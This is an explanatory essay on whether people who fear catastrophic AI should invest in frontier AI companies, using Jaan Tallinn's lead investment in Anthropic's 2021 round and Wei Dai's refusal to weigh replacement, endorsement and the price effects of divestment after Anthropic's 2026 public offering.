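# Investing in frontier AI companies despite doubts about their safety

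## The question, and the 2021 funding round that raised it

Frontier AI companies, the ones that train the most capable general AI models, need a lot of capital. Some of it has come from people who think that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Others who share that fear have abstained, which here means declining an available investment because of its expected effects or its meaning. Both groups say they want the same outcome, so they disagree mostly about whether abstaining changes anything and what other people infer from an investment.

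The main example is Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which a group of former OpenAI employees founded at the start of 2021 under Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela. That May, Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, invested early in the AI company DeepMind, and has long funded research on the dangers of AI. Wei Dai, a computer engineer best known for an early design for digital money and his work on decision theory, was also invited to invest in the initial round but declined.

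Tallinn argues in his defence that prominent AI founders can easily raise money, so Anthropic would have found its funds without him. He also gives more to AI safety work as his wealth grows, and he thinks the world needs that giving most if AI advances quickly. Dai did not want to signal that starting another AI company was good for safety, or that he thought Anthropic's key people were likely to be careful enough. He also wanted to avoid taking part in activities he thought raised the risk of catastrophe, or having a financial interest that might bias him in the company's favour.

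### How a startup raises money

A young company that spends more than it earns can keep going by selling shares in itself, usually in rounds. In each round, a group of investors buys newly created shares on broadly the same terms. The first large round is conventionally called Series A, the next Series B, and so on. One investor, the lead, typically negotiates the price with the founders and puts in a large part of the money, and then the others join.

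The price of the new shares implies a valuation, which is what the whole company would be worth if every share had that price. An investor who puts $10 million into a company worth $100 million, counting the new cash, owns a tenth of it. At a valuation of $50 million, the same investment buys a fifth, so a lower valuation means the founders give up more of the company to raise the same amount. Later rounds create more shares and shrink every existing shareholder's fraction.

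Most investors of this kind are venture capital firms. They pool money from pension funds, university endowments and rich families, and spread it over many startups, hoping that a few large successes will pay for the failures. Because a venture firm owes its backers a return, founders who expect to put something else ahead of profit have a reason to prefer individuals who invest their own money.

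A share normally carries both a claim on the company's profits and a vote, but a company can separate the two. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes several such arrangements. Each Class A share has one vote. Class N shares, which mainly belong to business partners, have the same claim on profits but no vote, except where the law requires one. A company that the founders own was to receive a single Class F share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits. The size of an investor's holding is therefore a poor guide to how much say they have. An investor may also get a seat on the board of directors, or the right to send an observer, who attends board meetings without voting.

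Small investors often do not appear on the list of shareholders because their money goes into a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company that exists only to hold one block of shares for several people. The SPV's manager usually casts the votes, although some SPVs have pass-through voting, which lets each contributor decide how to vote their portion of the shares.

In a public offering, a company puts its shares on a stock exchange where anyone can buy them. The company can create new shares and keep the proceeds, and existing holders can sell some of their own shares and keep that money. Anthropic planned to do both in its offering, which took place in November 2026. *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put the offering at $81 billion. After a public offering, most purchases are trades between investors and the company receives nothing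 from them, whereas a buyer in 2021 was giving money to Anthropic itself.

### Counterfactual impact and endorsement

The counterfactual impact of an investment is the difference between what happens if the investor invests and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose someone puts $10 million into a round, and other people would have supplied $9 million of it if she had declined. Her impact on the company's budget is then $1 million. The other $9 million is called replacement, which is money that other investors would supply in place of someone who abstains.

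Money is only part of the comparison, though. The replacement might arrive six months late, at a lower valuation, or from a firm that presses for faster growth. An investor who abstained would also have had $10 million to spend on something else. A full account of what she changed has to include all of this, and outsiders can see hardly any of it.

Endorsement, by contrast, is the approval that others read into an investment, whether or not the investor intends it. An engineer wondering whether to join a new AI company cannot observe how careful its leaders will be under pressure, so she may look at who has invested. If a man who has spent years warning about AI has bought shares, she may infer that he looked into the company and was satisfied. He may have bought them for another reason, perhaps because he thought his money made no difference. A venture firm's money would have paid for the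 same computers without supporting the same inference. So even if Tallinn is right that others would have funded Anthropic, that does not answer Dai.

### The first two rounds

Anthropic said the $124 million would pay for computationally intensive research into large AI systems that people can steer, interpret and rely on. The difficulty is that the same spending buys both safety research and more capable models. Besides Tallinn, the participants Anthropic named were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google; James McClave; and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which is now Polaris Ventures, according to the EA Forum. Anthropic said there were also others, whom it did not name.

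No venture capital firm is on that list. Some may be among the unnamed "others", but startups tend to advertise well-known backers, so venture firms probably played a small part. This had changed by the third round, when Anthropic gave a board seat to Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture firm Spark Capital. Tallinn's explanation is that the founders did not want the profit motive of venture capital to heavily influence their first strategy. The list is consistent with that explanation, but also with venture firms having been unwilling to fund expensive research with no product in sight.

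At least one other participant has described his purpose much as Tallinn does. Moskovitz told *The New York Times* that he and his wife Cari invested "to promote safety" (reproduced in Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). He also served as a board observer.

Anthropic's valuation in the first round is uncertain. The company published no valuation with its announcement. Dai remembers $1 billion, while NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* gives about $461 million, a figure from PitchBook, which sells data on private investments. If both figures include the new money, investors received about 12 per cent of the company on Dai's figure and about 27 per cent on PitchBook's. If PitchBook's figure excludes the new money, adding it gives $585 million, still far below Dai's. Neither figure is clearly more reliable, because Dai was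 writing from memory four years later and PitchBook often has to estimate.

The gap has some bearing on the argument, because founders with eager investors do not usually sell a quarter of their company for $124 million unless they are accepting a worse price to choose their investors. Tallinn thinks something like this happened. He has said that Anthropic could have raised as much elsewhere, perhaps at a better valuation.

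Reports also differ on whether Tallinn or Amodei contacted the other first. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023) reports that Tallinn contacted Amodei as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI. According to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), Amodei was looking for investors in early 2021 and approached Tallinn among others. Semafor's article was published closer to the events and draws on an interview with Tallinn, but the two accounts may describe different conversations.

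Dai says that Anthropic came to him. He says it invited a number of people from the rationalist and effective altruist communities, two overlapping groups where worry about AI was common long before most investors shared it, and he suspected that the company wanted their implicit approval. In the funding announcement, Amodei mentioned "investors that support us in this mission". This is weak evidence for Dai's suspicion, because founders say similar things in most funding announcements, but it does show that Anthropic presented its shareholders as believers in its purpose.

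Dai considered a more flattering explanation, that Anthropic wanted people worried about AI to hold it to account, but the terms put him off. As he recalls, people like him would have invested through an SPV and had no votes, and the manager who would have voted on their behalf was not known for much concern about AI risk. Anthropic answered that startups commonly do this. Dai accepts this but points out that the company could have chosen pass-through voting. No public document confirms these terms, and they may not have applied to Tallinn, who was leading the round.

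About a year later, Anthropic raised $580 million in its Series B from a group led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt in November 2022. His colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh also took part, and McClave, Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again. Tallinn has since said that FTX invested $500 million and received non-voting shares. That would be 86 per cent of the round and four times the total raised in Series A.

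Bankman-Fried did not invest in Anthropic's first round, though critics sometimes treat the two rounds as one and list him among the people who got the company started. By the time FTX's money arrived, Anthropic had about 40 employees and a year of published research, so an investor could judge it on more than the reputation of its founders and backers.

### Where the two men gave their accounts

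Neither man publicly explained his decision when he made it. Tallinn told Semafor in April 2023 that his general approach to AI companies was to try to "displace money that doesn't care". He also said he had been of two minds about Anthropic, because another competitor might speed up the technology. The earliest public mention Dai could later point to is an online comment from 2023. He had formed his view of Amodei's thinking on safety from one of Amodei's private documents, and thought it bad manners to discuss it openly until others had written about the company's views.

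The fuller accounts come from two 2025 discussions on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI risk discuss it. The first was about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal for "open global investment", in which companies building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do) would let investors from around the world buy shares, so that ownership of the technology spreads through ordinary markets. Dai objected that this would legitimise enormous gains for founders and early investors who, in his view, had made catastrophe more likely, and he mentioned that he had passed up the chance to be one of them. A defender of the model replied that society should be slow to confiscate what people earned under the existing rules, and that governments could still tax the largest fortunes more heavily.

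The second discussion followed an essay which argued that Anthropic's early researchers had sped up AI development since their time at OpenAI while justifying it as safety work. Its author acknowledged that the essay argued only one side. Tallinn replied in the comments, where he first corrected the claim about FTX and then defended what he called, roughly, a policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He brought up Dai's refusal himself and called the criticism of his own policy fair from one point of view. Dai then joined the discussion and restated his reasons.

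These are recollections by people who knew how things had turned out. By 2025 Anthropic was planning a round at $170 billion, and one reader asked Dai for older proof that he had declined because of the risk rather than because he expected a poor return. The 2023 comment supports his account, but it too came two years after the decision. Part of Tallinn's account is open to a similar doubt. NDTV Profit relays a CNBC report, citing people familiar with the investment, that he did not expect Anthropic to be profitable. If so, funding safety work from the proceeds can hardly have been his main motive for this investment, though it may well be his policy across the more than 100 startups he has backed. The argument for investing to fund safety work might still be good even if it did not motivate him in 2021.

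### The parts of the question

Whether Tallinn or Dai chose better depends on several considerations, which may favour different answers. The most concrete are whether other investors would have supplied the money, how soon and at what price, and whether declining to buy has any effect once the shares trade on an exchange. The signal Tallinn's investment sends has to be judged separately, because another investor could replace his money but not his reputation.

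A shareholder may also be able to restrain a company through votes or private advice, but owning a stake may make the shareholder less critical of it. The returns matter too, if they pay for safety work that nobody else would have funded and arrive while that work can still help.

Even if all of those effects were zero, some people would still hold that people should not take part in building something they believe may be catastrophic, and that "someone else would have done it" is no excuse. Facts about the market for startup shares will not resolve this moral dispute.

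It is hard to judge now whether Anthropic's first investors were right to invest. The company's effect on the world is still unfolding, and nobody can observe what would have happened if they had declined. Tallinn has tried to imagine a world in which he had not invested, and says it does not look obviously better to him, though he acknowledges that the difference may not have appeared yet.

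## Would other investors have supplied the money?

Tallinn doubts that refusing would have made the world better, partly because he thinks someone else would have paid. This is the replacement argument: if one investor declines, another steps in, the company gets its money anyway, and the refusal achieves nothing. Stated in full, it has four premises:

1. The company would have raised the same sum anyway.
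2. It would have raised that sum on similar terms.
3. The money would have arrived at about the same time.
4. The people supplying it would have been no more careful about the technology than the investor who abstained.

If all four are true, abstaining would not have improved anything through its effect on funding. What other people infer from an investment and whether replaceability morally excuses it are separate questions.

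Any one of the premises can be false while the rest are true. Suppose a lead investor drops out of a $124 million round. The other investors might cover only half of his share, leaving the company with less money. They might cover all of it, but only at a valuation of $600 million instead of $1 billion, so the company has to sell about 21 per cent of itself rather than 12 per cent to raise the same amount. They might pay in full at the old price, but only after six more months of meetings, during which the company can rent fewer computers and make fewer job offers. Or the replacement might be more careful than the investor who left, perhaps someone with the same fears who insists on a vote, in which case abstaining would have helped even though the budget stayed the same.

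When investors are eager, money tends to come in full, quickly and on good terms, so the premises about amount, terms and timing often hold or fail together. The premise about carefulness may not hold with them, because eager investors make replacement more certain, but most of them will never have worried about AI.

### Tallinn's "displace money" policy

Tallinn says that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds. In most of the alternative histories he can imagine, venture firms fund Anthropic from the start, as they did several other companies founded by people who left OpenAI. He does not name those companies. When a critic on LessWrong suggested that Anthropic would have had a harder time starting without him and Moskovitz, he flatly denied it. The critic partly conceded, accepting that venture firms were probably interested enough by 2021 to supply a few hundred million dollars.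 Neither cited a rival offer or any other record from the time.

Tallinn's stated aim is to "displace money that doesn't care", which goes further than the replacement argument. For an investor who only wants to show that his money did no harm, it is enough that his replacement would have been just like him. Tallinn's policy does good only if the replacement would have been worse.

For the policy to work, the founders must also have limited the size of the round. If they had decided to sell a fixed number of shares, each share Tallinn bought was one that a less careful investor could not buy. If they would have taken all the money they could get, he displaced nobody and only gave Anthropic more to spend.

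A venture firm that misses out on one AI company still has its backers' money and may well invest it in another. So Tallinn could make Anthropic's shareholders more careful without making the industry's shareholders more careful overall, unless careful investors were rich enough to fill several companies' rounds. Semafor put his investments at more than $100 million across more than 100 startups, which is not much for an industry where one company's first round raised $124 million.

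By April 2023 he thought the plan had failed. He told Semafor that the AI companies he had funded, including Anthropic, worried in private but avoided acting on their worries in public. He was complaining about how little careful shareholders had achieved, which doesn't settle whether his money kept other investors out.

He worried that one more competitor would speed up the technology, but his decision to invest could not have added to that danger if Anthropic was sure to raise the same money from others. He may only have been uneasy that the company would exist at all, or he may have been less sure in 2021 than he is now that his money made no difference.

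### The venture firms that said no

Anjney Midha, an investor who helped Anthropic's founders look for money, remembers a much harder search. The title of 20VC's *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026), a podcast interview from April, reports that 21 of 22 venture firms refused. Podcast Digest's *The Early Days of Anthropic & How 21 of 22 VCs Rejected It*, a machine-written summary of the episode, adds that Midha had introduced the founders to these firms himself. Most of them reportedly asked what GPT-3 was. GPT-3 was OpenAI's 2020 language model, and the team that built it had largely become Anthropic's founders. According to the same summary, the founders hoped for $500 million and settled for about $100 million.

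Video Highlight's *The Early Days of Anthropic & How 21 of 22 VCs Rejected It*, a second automated summary, gives no amounts of money. Like the first, it reports that investors did not understand scaling, the idea that a model improves predictably as its makers increase its size, training data and computing power.

The details in these summaries are unreliable. Podcast Digest credits Bankman-Fried and Amazon with helping to close the first round, but Bankman-Fried invested a year later and Amazon not until 2023. Either Midha or the software mixed up events from different years. The $500 million figure may be part of the same confusion, since FTX put exactly that sum into the second round. If the figure is right, though, it counts heavily against Tallinn. Founders who wanted four times what they raised would have taken another investor's money as well as his, so his investment displaced nobody.

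The refusals are better supported, because Midha has told much the same story elsewhere. In Latent Space's *The Professor of Outputmaxxing*, an interview with a full transcript, he recalls how hard it was for Anthropic to get going and how many people said no. He says some declined because they had already invested in OpenAI. Those refusals didn't depend on how promising Anthropic looked. Venture firms have traditionally avoided backing direct rivals, so each firm with a stake in OpenAI meant one fewer that could replace an investor in Anthropic.

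Even if Midha's count is exact, one firm did not refuse, and a company needs only one lead investor with enough money. Most startups are turned down by most of the firms they approach, including startups that go on to raise everything they want. The founders may also have met firms without Midha's involvement. But Anthropic named no venture firm among its first investors. If one was willing, either it offered too little to matter or the founders preferred someone else.

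Forbes' *Investing Superstar Yasmin Razavi Turned A $75 Million Check* (2026) reports that venture capitalists were unconvinced by Anthropic in 2021, when the company had no public product and no revenue. Daniela Amodei told the magazine that investors did not find AI exciting then. Most traditional firms were still staying away in May 2023, when Razavi's firm, Spark Capital, led a $450 million round at a $5 billion valuation.

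Until then, according to Forbes, Anthropic had relied on $1.1 billion from billionaires such as Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. The first two rounds total only $704 million, so the larger figure probably includes the $300 million that Google had invested by April 2023. The Currency's *The investors with a new way to win in Silicon Valley* likewise describes Spark's arrival as relatively late for a venture investor. Spark invested $75 million, a sixth of the round. Razavi says it was the largest investment the firm had ever made, and that she wrote two long memos to persuade her partners.

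Refusals in 2023 are imperfect evidence of what investors would have done in 2021. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, and Forbes attributes the firms' reluctance to fear of spending billions on a company that would lose to its rivals. In 2021 Anthropic did not have to compete with ChatGPT and was asking for far less money. The firms Midha describes stayed out for a different reason, which was mostly that they did not understand what the company was trying to do. Still, firms that avoided Anthropic when it had a working model seem unlikely to have funded it when it had only a research plan.

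### How far to trust these accounts

Tallinn has been criticized for years for investing, and he would bear much less of the blame if the claim that Anthropic would have found the money anyway is true. He would also deserve no credit for getting the company started, which makes the claim a little more believable. As the lead investor, he was better placed than most to hear what other offers the founders had, though he would have been less likely to hear about every firm that had turned them down.

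Midha benefits from the opposite story, because he looks shrewder if more firms refused to invest. Roof's *Andreessen Horowitz General Partner Midha to Establish Compute Firm* describes him as an early personal investor in Anthropic, and he told Latent Space that his fund had put in a few hundred million dollars more in 2026. The story also supports his theory that hardship made Anthropic disciplined and that AI companies become fragile when they raise too much too early. An account of early rejection also makes a company's success more impressive, and Daniela Amodei spoke to Forbes for an article that mentioned rumors of a public offering later that year.

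Casado (2023) made the oldest and least dramatic of these statements in *Anjney Midha*, writing that when Anthropic began, most of the industry doubted scaling would continue to work. He was announcing that Midha had joined the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, so he too had a reason to praise Midha's foresight. But he was writing only two years after the first round, for readers who had been investing at the time and could have contradicted him.

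One investor said on The Full Ratchet, a venture capital podcast, that his firm met Dario Amodei when Anthropic was raising money at a valuation of about $4 billion and again at about $18 billion. He said the firm missed out both times and that this gives him nightmares.

Tallinn and Midha may both be largely right. Venture firms may have refused Anthropic while the founders were also wary of venture firms, and 21 rejections could make anyone prefer another kind of investor. The low price that PitchBook estimates for the first round fits either explanation, because founders with few offers would also have had to accept a low price.

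Tallinn and Midha disagree about what would have happened without Tallinn, and Midha's account has better support for 2021. Forbes and Casado both describe reluctant investors, although Casado probably relied on Midha for some of what he wrote. Anthropic's list of its first investors fits that description. The only evidence that venture firms would have supplied the same money, perhaps at a better price, is Tallinn's own statement.

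### Who the replacements would have been

Rich individuals, as well as venture firms, could have replaced Tallinn. Moskovitz, Schmidt and McClave were already in the round and might have put in more. A year later, Bankman-Fried's company invested $500 million in Anthropic. So Tallinn's most likely replacement was another rich individual, quite possibly one from the same circles who shared his fears. This makes it more plausible that Anthropic would have raised the money without him. It also weakens his reason for investing, because the money he displaced might have come from people who cared about safety as much as he did.

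The answer also depends on how many investors abstain. Suppose five investors each plan to put $25 million into a round, and each would add up to $6 million more if others dropped out. If one drops out, the other four add $24 million and the company is only $1 million short. If four drop out, the remaining investor adds $6 million and the company raises $31 million instead of $125 million. Each of the four could be right that the others would replace nearly all of the money if only one investor dropped out, but together they reduce the round by about three quarters.

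Tallinn has said that his policy of investing in AI and giving away the proceeds is linked in practice to those of Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that he co-founded. His critic on LessWrong wanted all such investors to refuse together, so that another company building AGI would not get started. This would have threatened Anthropic much more than one man's refusal, because the company would then have depended on the venture firms that Midha remembers turning it down. The critic conceded that a joint refusal would have alienated the founders and lost these investors whatever influence they had.

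If venture firms had supplied the money instead, they might have treated Anthropic differently. Tallinn told Semafor that Anthropic could have released Claude, its chatbot, much earlier but waited because of safety concerns. Investors who owed their backers a return would have had more reason to object to the delay, although the founders might have overruled them.

Razavi's time on the board gives some idea of what a venture investor asks for. Daniela Amodei told Forbes that Razavi pressed the founders to treat programming as a separate market and expected that market to be huge. This was good commercial advice, and by April 2026 Anthropic's coding tool was earning revenue at a rate of $2.5 billion a year. The advice also gave the company a stronger reason to compete on what its models could do. It is unclear how much Razavi changed, since Midha says coding was Anthropic's top priority from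 the first day.

### Early money and late money

The dates weaken Tallinn's comparison of Anthropic with other companies founded by former OpenAI staff. Thinking Machines Lab, the company of OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in a seed round in 2025, according to Tech News for G33ks' *The Seed 100* (2026). Seed rounds are normally smaller than the Series A rounds that follow them, but this one was 16 times the size of Anthropic's first round, a Series A in 2021. Founders from outside OpenAI could also raise large sums by then. Advanced Machine Intelligence, co-founded by Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026.

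Tallinn is right about prominent AI founders today, but money raised in 2024 or later is weak evidence of what investors would have funded in 2021. ChatGPT did not exist then, and few venture investors had made a fortune from a language model. Tech News for G33ks describes investors who now fear missing the next great company more than losing money on failures. Anthropic's success probably contributed to that fear, and if so, the later rounds are partly a result of the 2021 investments. A fair comparison would need a group that left a leading laboratory around 2021 and asked venture firms for about $100 million before it had anything to sell.

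In the LessWrong discussion of Dai's refusal, one commenter told him that he could have invested and then criticised Anthropic in public, since his money would have been trivial next to the company's other funding. Another replied that this may be true of investors now, but that early investors make far more difference to whether a company gets funded.

There are good reasons to agree with the reply. Someone deciding in 2021 could judge only a team and a research plan, and would hardly have invested without already believing in scaling. An investor in 2026 can look at billions of dollars of sales, so many more people are willing to replace an investor who declines. A young company has no income to make up for missing investment. Early money also pays for the results that persuade later investors. Those who joined Anthropic's second round could examine a year of research that the first round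 had funded.

Forbes reports that by mid-2026 Anthropic had raised $65 billion in a single round at a valuation of $965 billion. An investor who declined to put in $50 million would have withheld less than a thousandth of that round. Investors have also become less reluctant to back rival companies. Altimeter Capital, for example, has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. The firm that missed the $4 billion and $18 billion rounds provides a rough natural test of whether other investors replace missing money in later rounds. Anthropic closed both rounds without the firm, although nobody can tell whether its money would have made them larger.

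The small size of early rounds partly offsets all this. Many people in 2021 were rich enough to cover a $50 million gap alone, while nobody could do that for $65 billion. Anthropic was short of willing investors in 2021, but its founders needed to find only a few more.

The reply also applies better to Tallinn than to Dai. Dai recalls that he would have invested through an SPV, whose manager could have asked another contributor to put in a little more. Losing a lead investor such as Tallinn is a bigger problem, because others often wait until someone has agreed a price with the founders.

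### A worked example

Suppose one investor withholds $50 million of Anthropic's $124 million first round. The $50 million is illustrative, because Anthropic's announcement did not give each investor's share. The company's shortfall is the $50 million multiplied by the fraction that no other investor replaces.

| Share of the $50 million that others replace | Others supply | Company lacks | Company raises |
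| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | $45 million | $5 million | $119 million |
| 50% | $25 million | $25 million | $99 million |
| 20% | $10 million | $40 million | $84 million |

The round shrinks by 4 per cent if other investors replace 90 per cent of the withheld money, and by almost a third if they replace 20 per cent. The evidence does not show which row is closest to the truth. If only Tallinn had withdrawn, a guess above 50 per cent seems reasonable, because other rich people were already investing and some could have added more. If everyone in the round who was worried about AI had withdrawn together, more than $50 million would have been withheld, and 20 per cent would be a better guess at the share venture firms would have replaced.

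The second round came about a year after the first. If Anthropic had planned to spend its $124 million evenly over that year, it would have spent a little over $10 million a month, so a $5 million gap would equal about two weeks of spending and a $40 million gap nearly four months. If the company was spending more slowly, even the larger gap might have had no effect, because new money would have arrived before the old money ran out. Slower spending is possible, since Anthropic had only about 40 employees when the second round closed, though renting computers to train large models can cost more than salaries.

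Suppose other investors replace the whole $50 million but take six months to do it. The company has $74 million in the meantime and spends about $60 million of it, at $10 million a month, so it doesn't run out. The delay matters only if the company needs to sign large contracts for computers at the start. But if the missing investor was the lead and everyone else was waiting for him, the whole $124 million could be six months late, and the founders would have to spend those months with hardly any staff or equipment.

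A six-month delay in funding could have mattered a great deal to Anthropic. If it had pushed the second round back by six months too, that round would have fallen in about November 2022, the month FTX went bankrupt. FTX supplied most of the money in that round, so Anthropic might have had to do without it. Anthropic would then have been looking for other investors just as ChatGPT came out, which might have made them more curious about chatbots or convinced them that OpenAI had already won. An investor in 2021 could not have foreseen any of this, but it shows that replacing all the money a few months late can have very different results from replacing it on time.

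The delay would have affected Anthropic's rivals much less. OpenAI had its own funding, and Forbes reported that when it released ChatGPT, Anthropic did not yet have enough money to fully train Claude to compete with it. Losing six months at Anthropic would therefore mainly have lengthened OpenAI's lead, at least in those years, rather than delaying the most capable models by six months. That longer lead would be a drawback of abstaining if Anthropic is the more careful company. But it would also have put OpenAI under less pressure during those months, which would be a benefit if a second strong competitor made everyone hurry.

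## What abstaining does once shares are publicly traded

Anthropic's first investors bought newly created shares from the company (primary purchases). Since its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, most buyers have bought from other shareholders (secondary purchases).

In the offering, Anthropic sold 956,351,354 new shares and existing holders sold another 23,648,646, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). At $83 each, the shares brought in about $81.3 billion, of which roughly $79.4 billion went to Anthropic, before fees, and roughly $2 billion to the sellers, mostly its co-founders. Financial Express' *Anthropic’s blockbuster IPO* reports that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Microsoft also agreed to buy $26 billion of shares at the same price in private placements.

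Shares opened at about $111, 34 per cent above $83, but buyers paid that money to other shareholders, not to Anthropic. Declining to buy on the exchange can therefore affect Anthropic only through the share price, which still matters to a company that expects to sell more shares or pay staff with them. Anthropic may well need to sell more, because it has agreed to spend about $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing. *Anthropic IPO* (2026), an opinion piece in The Business Times, estimates that the company's cash and the proceeds of the offering would cover about a quarter of this. Future revenue may cover the rest, but if it falls short, Anthropic will have to raise more money from investors or lenders.

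### How abstaining can lower the price

*The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (Robert Heinkel, Alan Kraus and Josef Zechner, 2001) sets out the standard theory. In its model, some companies pollute, and they can become clean by paying a fixed cost. All investors dislike risk. Green investors also refuse to own polluters, while the others are indifferent to pollution.

Somebody has to own every share. If green investors refuse to hold shares in polluting companies, other investors must hold more of them, which leaves those investors more exposed if the companies do badly. They accept the extra risk only if the shares are cheaper. A lower price for the same expected profits means a higher expected return, which is the company's cost of capital.

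Suppose a company's shares will be worth $100 on average in a year, and sell for $92 today when every investor is willing to own them. The $8 discount compensates investors for bearing the risk. If a fifth of investors abstain, the rest must each hold 25 per cent more. In a simple version of the model, with no other risky shares to buy, the discount also grows by 25 per cent, to $10. The price falls to $90, and the expected return rises from 8.7 to 11.1 per cent.

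A polluter then compares the cost of becoming clean with the higher share price it would get. Using realistic numbers, Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner found that green investors needed to control roughly 20 per cent of the money before any polluter would change. They estimated that green investors actually controlled no more than 10 per cent.

The companies in this model change because green investors will buy their shares once they do. An investor who abstains from a frontier AI company gives it this reason to change only if the investor would buy once the company met a stated condition, and only if the company could meet that condition and still have a business.

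### How large the effect is

The example with the $8 discount exaggerates, because real investors have substitutes. If some of them avoid one technology company, others can buy more of it and sell some of their shares in similar companies, so their total risk hardly changes. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen (2021) take account of this in *The Impact of Impact Investing*. For a group of target companies about as volatile as the whole market, their approximation can be written as:

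increase in cost of capital ≈ *m* × *s* × (1 − *ρ*²) × *a* / (1 − *a*)

Here *m* is the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe government debt, *s* is the target companies' share of the stock market, and *a* is the fraction of investors' money that abstains. The correlation *ρ* measures how closely the target companies' returns follow those of the rest of the market. If *ρ* were 1, abstaining would have no effect, because the other shares would be perfect substitutes.

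Suppose investors avoid a group of AI companies that make up 20 per cent of the market. Suppose also that the extra return on shares is 5 per cent a year and the correlation is 0.9.

| Money that abstains | Increase in the companies' cost of capital |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.002 percentage points |
| 10% | 0.02 percentage points |
| 50% | 0.19 percentage points |
| 80% | 0.76 percentage points |

If investors holding a tenth of all money abstained, a company that needed to earn 9 per cent on a new data centre would need to earn 9.02 per cent instead. That difference would stop few projects. Using data on investors who follow environmental and social criteria, Berk and van Binsbergen estimated that the actual effect on the cost of capital was well under a hundredth of a percentage point. They calculated that such investors would need more than 80 per cent of all investable wealth to change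 it by more than one percentage point. They also detected no effect on companies' cost of capital when the companies gained or lost an approved status.

Anthropic alone is a somewhat different case, because one young company's shares have fewer close substitutes and swing more than the market. A company valued at $1.5 trillion makes up 2 per cent of a $75 trillion market. Assuming its shares have a correlation of 0.6 with the market and are three times as volatile, which multiplies the result by nine, Anthropic's cost of capital would rise by about 0.06 percentage points if a tenth of all money abstained. Its profits lie mostly in the future, which makes its share price sensitive to the cost of capital. If each extra tenth of a point lowered the price by 2.5 per cent, the price would fall by about 1.6 per cent, and Anthropic would have raised roughly $1.3 billion less from its $79.4 billion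 sale.

On the same assumptions, an investor with $1 billion who refuses to own Anthropic shares costs the company about $150,000. Her proportional share of Anthropic would have been worth $20 million, so other investors replace more than 99 per cent of what she withholds.

Some evidence points to larger effects. *The Price of Sin* (Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk, 2009) compared American tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies, which many institutions avoid, with otherwise similar companies. The avoided companies returned roughly 3 percentage points more a year, over a hundred times the effect in the table when investors with a tenth of the money abstain. If abstaining caused the whole gap, it would be a serious obstacle to raising money. But *Sin Stocks Revisited* (David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi, 2017) found that the gap disappears after allowing for how profitable these companies are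 and how cautiously they expand. The threat of lawsuits could also make investors demand higher returns from a tobacco company, whatever they think of smoking.

Prices may also respond more than Berk and van Binsbergen's formula implies because many large funds follow fixed rules and do not buy more when a share becomes cheap. Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen (2021) argue in *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* that a dollar moved into the stock market raises its total value by about five dollars. The effect is probably smaller for a single company, because investors can replace its shares with others more easily than they can replace the whole market.

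The same effect may have appeared on the day Anthropic listed. The Nasdaq Composite index fell more than 2 per cent, and the economist Mohamed El-Erian thought investors were selling other shares to buy Anthropic's, according to Asianet Newsable. He compared this to a very large new borrower raising interest rates for everyone. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, cites a different explanation from *The Guardian*, that investors were worried about the outlook for AI. One day of trading isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. If El-Erian's is, Anthropic's offering made it slightly more expensive for other companies, including rivals such as Google, to raise money.

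### When costlier money makes a company worse

A higher cost of capital can push a company in the opposite direction from the one abstainers want, contrary to what the theory so far assumes. *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue, 2023) studied companies' greenhouse gas emissions relative to their sales and found that heavy polluters became more polluting when their financing costs rose. Companies that were already clean barely improved when their financing costs fell, since they had little pollution left to cut.

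Hartzmark and Shue's explanation is that a polluter short of money tends to keep its old plant running and postpone buying cleaner equipment. The equipment costs a lot now and pays off later, while the old plant brings in cash immediately.

A frontier AI company could react similarly. Safety research and long testing before a release cost money and bring in little revenue soon, so a company short of funds may be tempted to cut them. Anthropic's computing contracts make this more plausible. Business Today reports that the company must pay more than $70 billion under them within 12 months, and it cannot easily reduce that bill if investors become reluctant. But the comparison with pollution is limited, because an AI company short of money may also train a smaller model, which people worried about its most capable systems would welcome. Hartzmark and Shue studied industries where the dirty product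 was established and the clean alternative needed new investment, whereas in AI the most capable model usually needs the new investment.

### What one refusal could have changed in November 2026

Investors reportedly asked for six to seven times as many shares as Anthropic offered. Financial Express cites reports that orders approached $500 billion, which the company has not confirmed. The true demand was probably smaller, because investors in a popular offering often ask for more shares than they want, expecting to receive only some of them. Even if two thirds of the orders were inflated in this way, the rest would have been enough to buy all the offered shares twice.

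If an investor due to receive $50 million of shares had withdrawn, the banks running the sale could have given those shares to someone who had asked for more. Anthropic would have received the same $50 million on the same day at the same price. The replacement argument's premises about amount, terms and timing were therefore almost certainly true for this purchase, though the evidence for them in 2021 is weak.

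A refusal could have mattered if it had led the banks to set a lower price. Each dollar off the price would have cost Anthropic about $956 million, so even a tiny chance of causing a cut had some value. But the chance was very small. The shares closed on their first day at $97.17, which suggests Anthropic could have lost many buyers and still sold every share at $83.

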